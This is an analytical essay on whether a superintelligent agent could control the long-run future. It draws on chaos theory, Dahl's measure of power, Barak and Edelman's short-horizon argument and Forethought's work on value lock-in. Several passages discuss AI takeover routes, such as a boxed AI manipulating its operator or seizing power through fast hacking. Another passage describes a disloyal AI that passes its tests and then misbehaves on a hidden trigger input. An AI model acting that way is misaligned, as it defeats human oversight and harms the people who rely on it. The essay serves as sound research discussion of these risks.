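# Whether a superintelligent agent could control the long-run future

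## What it means to control an outcome

A superintelligent agent is one that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far into the future such an agent could bring about outcomes it chooses. Some expect its advantage over humans to shrink as its plans get longer, because the world is too unpredictable for long plans to work. Others think it could set the basic character of civilisation for millions of years. An action's horizon is the time between the action and the outcome the agent wants from it. The disagreement is about how long a horizon can get before choosing an outcome no longer makes that outcome more likely.

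Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often assume, without arguing for it, that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) retells an extreme version in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark to its operator, the operator speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends with the AI possessing lethal factories. AI Impacts, a research group, thinks the story is ridiculous because the plan must at some point depend on something that no intelligence can predict. It adds that few people's worries depend on the story. A more common assumption in arguments about catastrophic risk is that an AI that took power from humans would then decide what happens for the rest of time. This needs a separate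 argument, because taking power might require control over ten years, while deciding what the world is like in a million years requires control over a period a hundred thousand times longer.

### Prediction, influence and control

To control an outcome is to make it likely despite disturbances. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room by measuring it repeatedly, turning the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. If a cold front arrives or someone opens a window, the room cools a little and the heating comes on. The thermostat can do this for a whole winter without any information about what will happen in the next hour.

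Predicting an outcome is a different ability from controlling it. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot change when it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, distinguish predicting from steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that prediction has a natural score, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened.

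Influence is weaker than control. An agent influences the future if it makes the future different from what it would have been, whether or not in a direction it chose. The standard illustration comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1972 talk *Predictability*, subtitled "Does the Flap of a Butterfly's Wings in Brazil Set Off a Tornado in ..." Lorenz left the question open, but he began with two remarks that people tend to omit when they repeat the example. If one flap can produce a tornado, so can every other flap of every other butterfly, and if a flap can produce a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change their order. So even if a butterfly could influence whether a tornado forms in Texas, it could not control the outcome, because it would have no way of knowing whether flapping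 would cause a tornado or prevent one.

Real butterflies may not have even this much influence. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that friction between air molecules damps out such a small motion long before it could affect a storm. They treat this as separate from whether the equations of the atmosphere are sensitive to their starting conditions. Readers who agree with them can substitute a thunderstorm for the butterfly.

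### A measure of control

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed measuring one person's power over another as the probability that the second person does something if the first acts, minus the probability that they would do it anyway. If the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 when the President appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 when he does not, the President's power over the Senate is 0.3. In another of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him, so Dahl's power over the student is 0.98. A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" the traffic to keep to the right has zero power, because the drivers would have kept to the right without him.

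Dahl meant his measure to be independent of what the person with power intends. For control, intention is the whole point, so the comparison needs a small change:

control over X = P(X, if the agent aims at X) − P(X, if the agent aims at something else)

Suppose a room will be at 20°C this evening with probability 0.97 if someone sets the thermostat to 20, and with probability 0.02 if they set it to 16. Their control is the difference, 0.95. For the butterfly, the two probabilities are equal, so control is zero even if its flap changed a great deal. Control can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming precisely because his father asked him to stay and mow the lawn.

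The distinction between influence and control matters most over long horizons. Imagine a conqueror who wants religion X to dominate the world a thousand years after her death. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X would have had a 0.01 probability of dominating if she had never lived. If she promotes X, the probability is 0.12. If she promotes Y, it is still 0.10, because her roads and common language help any religion spread, and later generations choose among religions for their own reasons. She has a great deal of influence, since X is at least ten times as likely to dominate whichever religion she promotes. But her control over whether X dominates is only 0.02, the difference between the probabilities when she promotes X and when she promotes Y. Much of what people say about the lasting effects of great historical figures is evidence of their influence but doesn't show whether they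 had control.

Any measure of control applies to a particular outcome at a particular time horizon. Dahl saw no valid way to add up power over different things. He could make ten students turn up to an examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying, but he thought the question of who had more power had no answer. Similarly, an agent might have nearly complete control over whether humans exist in ten thousand years and none over what language they speak. Control also depends on whether the agent acts once or keeps making corrections. Each action of a thermostat affects the room for only minutes, but the thermostat can keep the room warm all winter by acting repeatedly.

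### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The usual reason for doubting that an intelligent agent could control the distant future is chaos. Heninger and Johnson argue that an intellect with only approximate knowledge of the present cannot predict the future even approximately for long. They are replying to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could be certain of the entire past and future.

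A chaotic system is one in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. (The formula works while the difference is small. Growth slows down later, because two states of the atmosphere can only be so different.) Let δ₀ be the error in measuring the present, and suppose that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

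T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds only about 2.3/λ to the horizon. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) includes among the limits on any algorithmic agent that the horizon is finite when λ is positive and observations have finite precision.

The planets are a good example because physicists know the equations of their motion very well. The astronomer Jacques Laskar explains in *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) that an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Instruments a million times more precise would delay this by only 60 million years. *Highly stable evolution of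 Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) finds that an error of 1 centimetre grows to the Earth's distance from the Sun in 90 to 150 million years; Laskar's rate gives about 130 million.

Lorenz estimated that errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days, so halving them would extend the forecast by three days. On that figure alone, a thousandfold improvement in observation would add a month. Lorenz did not believe it would, because errors in the position of single clouds double within hours and then spread into the larger pattern. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the consequence. Suppose a model forecasts well for 7 days, and resolving details half the size adds only 3.5 days, because errors in the smaller details grow twice as fast. Halving the size again adds 1.75 days, and so on, so the total never passes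 14 days, even with infinitely many halvings. In a system like this, the forecast's length does not keep growing even logarithmically as measurement improves. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion strictly behave this way, but simulations agree with the two-week figure. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that in physics-based models tiny disturbances reach even planet-sized weather patterns after about two weeks.

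Chaos ruins some predictions much sooner than others. Nobody can say where on its orbit the Earth will be in 200 million years, yet *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* finds that the orbit itself hardly changes. Laskar and a colleague ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, all consistent with what astronomers know today, and in about 99 per cent of them the planets kept orbiting much as they do now. Lorenz likewise thought that weekly average temperatures might be predictable at ranges where the daily pattern was not. So chaos is less of an obstacle to an agent that cares about broad features of the future than to one that cares about details. However, Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably, so even broad features become unpredictable.

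It is unclear how much of this applies to human history. AI Impacts thinks that markets are probably chaotic to some extent but that this is hard to prove, and there is no agreed value of λ for a civilisation. A limit on prediction also doesn't automatically limit control, as the thermostat shows. *You can't predict a game of pinball* derives a limit on skill from the ball's chaotic path, but commenters on the essay objected that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table and do very well.

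### What "left to chance" can mean

People who doubt that anyone will control the long-run future often say that chance will decide it, but they can mean different things by this.

One limit on control is physical randomness. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos can amplify it into visible motion surprisingly fast. No amount of intelligence can remove this uncertainty. If the character of the far future depends on random events, such as exactly which people are born, then any agent would have almost no control over it.

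Competition that no one directs can also leave an outcome outside anyone's control. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Such a process need not be random. A well-informed observer might have predicted the spread of farming thousands of years ahead and still had no way to stop it.

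The remaining possibility is a succession of agents who undo one another's choices. Each ruler may have firm control while in office, but then a successor with other values takes over. Suppose there are two possible policies, and each new ruler keeps the existing one with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses between the two by tossing a coin. The founder's control over the policy after n successions is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.35 after ten successions and about 0.005 after fifty. If the probability of keeping the policy were 0.999, control after fifty successions would still be 0.95. Control in this case depends on how faithfully one ruler hands over to the next, and hardly at all on skill at forecasting. An agent that did not die, or that could copy its values exactly into its successors, would avoid most of this loss of control.

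### Five claims and three views

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out five claims about the long-run future in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In paraphrase, the claims are:

- A) Humans will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- B) Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life among the stars and push it quickly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
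- C) Moral reflection will reliably bring intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D) The choices of intelligent life will stay deeply uncertain, and at no point will anyone be able to predict them for the next thousand years.
- E) Intelligent life could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so that early events decide which form lasts.

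On A, B or C, the measure of control is near zero because the same thing happens whatever anyone aims at. On D it is near zero because what happens can vary, but has no reliable connection to what anyone aimed at a thousand years before. The measure can be large only on E, and only for agents who act before the outcome has settled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend E, mainly as a claim about what AGI would make feasible. They think D is unlikely, but allow that one could reasonably argue for any of the endings in A, B and C.

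E conflicts with the common opinion that over a long enough time the effects of anything we do will "wash out", with human extinction as the usual exception. The philosopher William MacAskill describes this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he answers that several developments fairly likely within our lifetimes, including AGI-enforced institutions, could have effects that do not wash out.

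Researchers hold different views of what a superintelligent agent could do. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superior intelligence helps mainly over short horizons, because the world is too chaotic to reward very elaborate long-term strategies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by machines could bring about lock-in, an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes, and could then pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Assadi argues that competition may well determine the long-run future regardless of what any agent wants, unless a world government, strong coordination between powers or a strong advantage for defenders restrains it.

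## The view that superior intelligence helps mainly in the short run

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman set out this view in 2022. They expected AI to surpass humans within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone would build a system that was far better than any human in many fields and could follow plans lasting years. They doubted that such a system could take control of the world from humans with their own AI tools, because they thought its advantage would be smallest in the long-range planning that a takeover seems to require.

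### Short-term and long-term goals

On this view, a goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Software, scientific papers and bridge designs all qualify. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Picking stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, while maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term one. The distinction depends on how complex the plan is and how many other agents it depends on, as well as on time.

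Barak and Edelman argue that humans will lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals exist and, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. They dispute the second condition. If AIs with short-term goals are nearly as useful, an AI trying to take over has to beat future humans who use those AIs as engineers, analysts and guards, which is much harder than beating humanity as it is today.

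Barak and Edelman's main reason is that information processing helps less the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose one forecaster uses a simple rule of thumb and another makes the best possible forecast from the available data. The gap between their errors is the most that intelligence can add. For tomorrow's weather, the gap is large because a detailed simulation does much better than the historical average for the date. Several weeks ahead, the gap nearly closes because the simulation is no longer informative. They think economic forecasts and most questions of strategy behave similarly.

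Another argument for this view concerns how developers train AI. Suppose a system gets a reward only after a long series of actions, and each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will have very few successes to learn from. This argument has held up less well than the one about forecasting, because developers have since found ways to train AI on much longer tasks.

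Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. If an adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose. The AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it found strategies with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works because of an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The firm would have to trust such a strategy and follow it to the end to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies like this work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

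I think the weak point of this thought experiment is the assumption that an AI executive's advantage must come from inexplicable strategies.

An AI executive could also make ordinary, explainable decisions faster than a human and with more information. A human executive could delegate those decisions to AI, but the more he delegates, the less his firm differs from one run by an AI.

### The Swedish scores

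For evidence about humans, Barak and Edelman use figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on the average scores of men in various elite occupations on the Swedish army's entrance tests. The population average on these tests is about 5, and the standard deviation is about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
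| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives make longer-range decisions than the professionals and earn more, but they score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about 3 standard deviations above average.

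The table supports Barak and Edelman less well than it first appears to. Executives of large firms score almost the same as lawyers and political scientists. Executives' average scores also rise with the size of the firm, even though a larger firm involves more people and so, by their definition, longer-term goals. A commenter on their essay also questioned how they sorted the occupations, since mathematicians can spend decades on one research programme while many politicians think mainly about the next election.

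A more basic problem is that firms and voters choose leaders for several traits at once. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and, say, charisma would produce the same scores. A simple model shows how. Let a person's aptitude for leadership be

S = wI + √(1 − w²) O

where I is intelligence and O is everything else that matters, both in standard deviations and independent of each other. Among people with aptitude S, the average intelligence is wS. If executives of large firms are 3 standard deviations above average in aptitude, their average intelligence of 0.85 implies that w is about 0.28.

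In this model the returns to intelligence never diminish, because each extra standard deviation adds 0.28 to aptitude however intelligent a person already is. Someone with intelligence 10 standard deviations above average, and an executive's usual level of the other traits, would have an aptitude of about 5.6, which fewer than one person in ten million reaches. Yet the average executive would still score only 0.85. The Swedish evidence is therefore compatible with large returns to intelligence as well as small ones, so this reply to it succeeds. But the reply doesn't show that the returns are large, because nobody knows whether a straight line fitted to humans would continue so far beyond them.

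AI Impacts accepts part of the original argument, but amends it to say that each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit as the horizon grows. The skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall, because working out which rules of thumb to use in a chaotic situation is itself difficult. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligent AI and humans with narrower AI tools may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero.

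### Twelve bounces

In Jeffrey Heninger's pinball example for AI Impacts, the limit on intelligence is easy to calculate. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two is L = 5 cm.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. Now compare a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ, so after the bounce the two paths diverge by an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

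2L dθ = (2L / R cos θ) db ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ. If the player's initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least about 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball that should hit the next disk in the centre would miss it.

Better measurement helps very little. With an initial error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the error grows to the radius of a disk in about 6 bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend this to about 10 bounces. The gain is ln 1000 / ln 5, or roughly 4.3 bounces, whatever the initial error.

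Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. The uncertainty principle permits much finer precision for an object as heavy as a steel ball, and a rough calculation using that precision gives a little over 20 predictable bounces. Vibration and the roughness of the surfaces would spoil the prediction well before then. Even without them, making the initial error millions of times smaller would not quite double the number of predictable bounces.

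*Limits of the Technological Singularity* gets a similar result from a simple equation.

In that 2020 paper, each new value of x is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. Making the initial measurement a million times more accurate extends the useful forecast only from 49 steps to 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than humans at planning. But a small advantage in prediction can be a large advantage in a contest. The paper notes that a trader who can predict the market five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate trading, and that a chess player who finds a better move just 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

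### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics object that if chaos prevented planning, it would prevent human planning as well. Humans build companies and run airlines even though markets and weather are chaotic for them too, and some people are far better than others at pinball, which is also chaotic.

Heninger's answer is that professionals stay out of the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and then do the same again. They rarely need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces. AI Impacts takes this to be typical of chaotic systems, in which people improve mostly by working on the parts they can predict. (Sometimes they can also steer the chaotic part itself.)

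The objection shows that we can't conclude, just because the world is chaotic, that a superintelligent agent could not carry out long plans. Barak and Edelman make a narrower claim about how much better than humans such an agent would be, but their claim also requires that humans have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting. Chaos theory doesn't establish this, and history is evidence against it. By Barak and Edelman's own account, the scientific revolution led to an economy about 10,000 times larger, even though people had much the same brains as hunter-gatherers. Humans in 1500 were evidently far from the limit of what they could predict and control. Barak and Edelman credit the growth to accumulated knowledge rather than individual brilliance, but AI systems can accumulate knowledge too.

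### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the missing premise. They think that in many areas trained humans are already close to the "irreducible error", which no forecaster could avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chess is different, in their view, because it rewards very fast sequential calculation, which few real tasks require.

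The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they had not meant a fixed biological limit. Irreducible error depends on the data and training available, so better polls make better forecasts possible. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost all of the available accuracy. This clarification makes their claim more plausible but also weaker, because a superintelligent agent might raise the limit by gathering data that no human team has.

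*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with "people acting with the help of AI", so any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people. This criticism is fair, but it applies less to Barak and Edelman, who compare AI with humans who have only short-term AI. The reply also notes that teams of a human and a computer once beat the best chess programs, until the human became useless around 2013. Speed doesn't explain every case in which AI outperforms humans. Humans had plateaued at about 40 per cent accuracy in predicting protein structures when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

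The same reply argues that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its benchmark, although Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions are unlike the novel geopolitical ones that matter to decision-makers. Parity would not falsify a prediction that AI will fail to pull ahead. On persuasion, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued humans in one-on-one debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and changing their minds in a debate does not harm them. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots,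 which are more relevant but don't show whether AI is more persuasive than humans.

There is some reason to think persuasion has limits. AI Impacts estimates that where neurons behave chaotically, errors in a simulation of them typically become significant in less than a second. An AI therefore could not reliably manipulate a person by simulating their brain and trying out sentences until one worked. Heninger and Johnson infer that precise, long-term control over a person would be difficult. But ordinary persuasion does not depend on simulating neurons. Barak and Edelman joke that a human's superior intelligence is of little use in getting a dog to give up a bone. Most owners can do it, though, by offering the dog something better.

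Narayanan and Kapoor have since said when their view would stop applying. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, they agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI matching top humans at virtually everything arrives and enters use within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends the framework, but only until a discontinuity such as AI that recursively improves itself. Their work is therefore better evidence about AI in the next few years than about a superintelligent agent.

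### Growth that does not settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. In a typical chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, the starting state eventually stops mattering. Whatever the weather is today, the best forecast for a date ten years from now is the usual range for the season. But wealth and technology have no bound that matters on the relevant timescales. They have kept growing for centuries without settling into a usual range, so an early advantage need not fade.

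Barak answered that one can split such a process into a trend and chaotic fluctuations around it. A simple rule predicts the trend about as well as anything can, and over a long period the fluctuations are noise. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones. Suppose a decision depends on 101 statements, each equally likely to be true or false, and an observer misjudges each one with probability 1 per cent. If the right decision depends on whether most of the statements are true, the observer will decide wrongly about 5 per cent of the time. If it depends on whether the number of true statements is odd or even, the observer will decide wrongly about 43 per cent of the time. An elaborate strategy in which every detail matters is more like the second case.

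Barak's answer is convincing about elaborate strategies, but it does not refute Kosoy's objection. An agent that takes part in the economy can change the trend as well as predict it. If two firms start out equal and one grows at 5 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, the first will be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. Its managers only need to make slightly better short-term decisions every year, which is what Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at. They don't need to forecast year 50. So an advantage confined to short-term tasks could still produce a large long-term advantage in resources. However, an agent could be rich in 50 years without having chosen what the world will be like.

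### Taking power with short plans

An agent that was no better than humans at long-range strategy could avoid relying on it. Barak and Edelman picture a takeover as a long project that might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. But they also expect AI to excel at hacking and engineering, and an attempt to break into a computer network succeeds or fails quickly. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the AI needs to find only one plan that works. If a series of quick steps like these were enough to take power, chaos over longer periods would offer humans little protection.

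Barak and Edelman's best answer is that humans could defend themselves with short-term AI, for instance by using it to write software with mathematical proofs of its security and to watch other AI systems. Whether that would be enough depends on the balance between attack and defence, which the limits on long-range prediction don't settle. The reply to them therefore shows that a takeover need not require a long horizon, but not that one would succeed. To control the world long after taking power, an agent would also need a way to keep pursuing its goals through events it could not foresee.

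## The view that machine-run institutions could fix the long run

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that could hold on to a goal through events nobody foresees. It would need an exact record of its purpose, AI staff that kept to the record, and enough power to stop anyone from interfering.

The argument is mostly about whether such an institution is feasible, not how likely anyone is to build one. It doesn't require superintelligence, because AI systems about as capable as humans would be enough. It does make two large assumptions: that somebody has solved the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend), and that a single power or coalition already dominates the world. A superintelligent agent that had taken over the world would meet the second assumption, but it would still have to make sure that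 its copies and successors kept its goals.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that four ideologies each have a 25 per cent chance of dominating the world in a million years. An event that raises one ideology's chance to 97 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each counts as lock-in. An event that puts one of them in charge for fifty years doesn't count if it leaves the long-run odds unchanged.

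The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This excludes cases where a dictator could abolish his own regime but is certain not to. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, regards such cases as central. The newer definition includes them, but it has the acknowledged drawback of not distinguishing a society that rashly made its first guess about how to live permanent from one that reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind.

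The definition of lock-in doesn't require anyone to have chosen the outcome, so accidental human extinction would count. An agent can therefore use lock-in to control the future only if its own aims determine which outcome becomes fixed.

### Storing a goal without losing any of it

Writing preserves goals poorly. Billions of people still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its writers about a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing a mind instead, such as a computer emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about how to interpret their wishes in difficult cases. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start the stored mind and ask it.

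A digital mind is a long string of bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability 1 per cent, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3 copies: 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

5 copies: 10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001

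or about 0.03 per cent and 0.001 per cent. Each further pair of copies makes an error another 25 to 30 times less likely.

Running a mind is harder than storing it, because a mistake in one step of a computation can spoil every later step. The remedy is to perform each step on several machines and pass on only the majority's answer. A computation with w steps has at most w times the error probability of a single step. With n copies, the error probability of a step falls roughly as e^(−cn), where c is a constant that depends on how reliable the machines are. To keep the overall risk at some small level ε, the institution therefore needs

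w e^(−cn) ≈ ε, or n ≈ (1/c) ln(w/ε)

The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each machine errs 1 per cent of the time, 11 copies keep the chance of any mistake in a million steps below 1 per cent, and 19 copies do the same for a trillion steps. (This treats the counting of votes as perfect. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to manage when the vote-counters are unreliable too.)

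When Forethought's report first appeared on a forum, a commenter, Trammell, asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of going a billion years without flipping. If the institution keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without an error. To protect against earthquakes and careless staff, the institution could keep five such sets in different places and replace any lost set within a day, which would take 25 times the original storage in total.

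The daily vote is essential. If nobody compared the copies until the billion years were up, almost all of them would have flipped, many several times, and the majority would be no more reliable than a coin toss. The scheme works by feedback, like a thermostat, so nobody has to forecast which bits will fail.

Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96 per cent of its storage on backups would lose to less careful rivals. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this much protection. This is a good answer, and the report reasonably treats this step of the argument as solid. But the calculation depends on errors being independent. Storing copies of a mind in different cities makes it unlikely that they will all burn on the same day, but they will still share every flaw in its reasoning.

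### Carrying the goal out faithfully

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about the next step, in which AI systems act on the stored goal. They accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it than AI companies do. The institution would need only human-level systems. It could ban AI that it didn't trust, so its own AI wouldn't have to compete, and it could spend years studying how one system thinks. The AI's values also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. A founder might prefer an AI to a long line of human heirs if it mostly shared her values and never had to hand over power again.

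They think that if alignment proves too hard, misaligned AI systems are more likely to rule the world than ordinary human politics is to continue. Such systems might then try to preserve goals that no human chose.

An AI that starts out aligned might still not remain so. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and its values may be mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be. Learning could then cause goal drift, an unintended change over time in what an agent or institution pursues. Error correction can't detect this, because every bit is the correct result of a correct computation. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes three kinds of safeguard:

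- **Resetting.** For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift. AI systems in routine jobs go back to a well-tested state often.
- **Cross-checking.** The institution briefs several fresh copies in different ways, for instance by giving them the same arguments in a different order. If their judgments differ, something irrelevant is affecting them. A majority vote removes the random part of the drift.
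- **Supervision.** Some jobs, such as research, require an AI to learn for a long time. Copies that have learned much less approve each of its designs, test its loyalty in simulated crises, and inspect its internal computations for signs that its goals have changed.

A disloyal system could pass its tests and then misbehave when it saw an input that testers can't produce but that it could recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. The proposed answer is to supervise the system whenever such an input appears, and to look inside it beforehand for the intention to misbehave. This requires AI that its supervisors can understand. The authors think an institution willing to pay for such AI could probably develop it.

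Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the forum version, described a failure that these safeguards might miss. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design of mind produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw that makes them believe it. Fresh copies would therefore accept it, supervisors would approve it, and the vote would be unanimous.

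Finnveden broadly agreed, but replied that an institution determined to avoid drift could be "unreasonably conservative": most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai responded that the value lost through lock-in may matter more than whether lock-in is feasible, since a method that wasted 99 per cent of the future's potential value would hardly be worth having. He also doubted that one can separate technology from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Finnveden's reply succeeds for an agent with a simple goal that it can achieve in a stagnant world, but it is much weaker for an agent that wants to get some complicated question right.

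The economist Robin Hanson raises a related problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He observes that software is immortal in principle, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". The best reply is that software rots mainly because people edit it and because the systems around it change. An old program on an old machine still does what it always did, and an institution that stored both could restore the original at any time.

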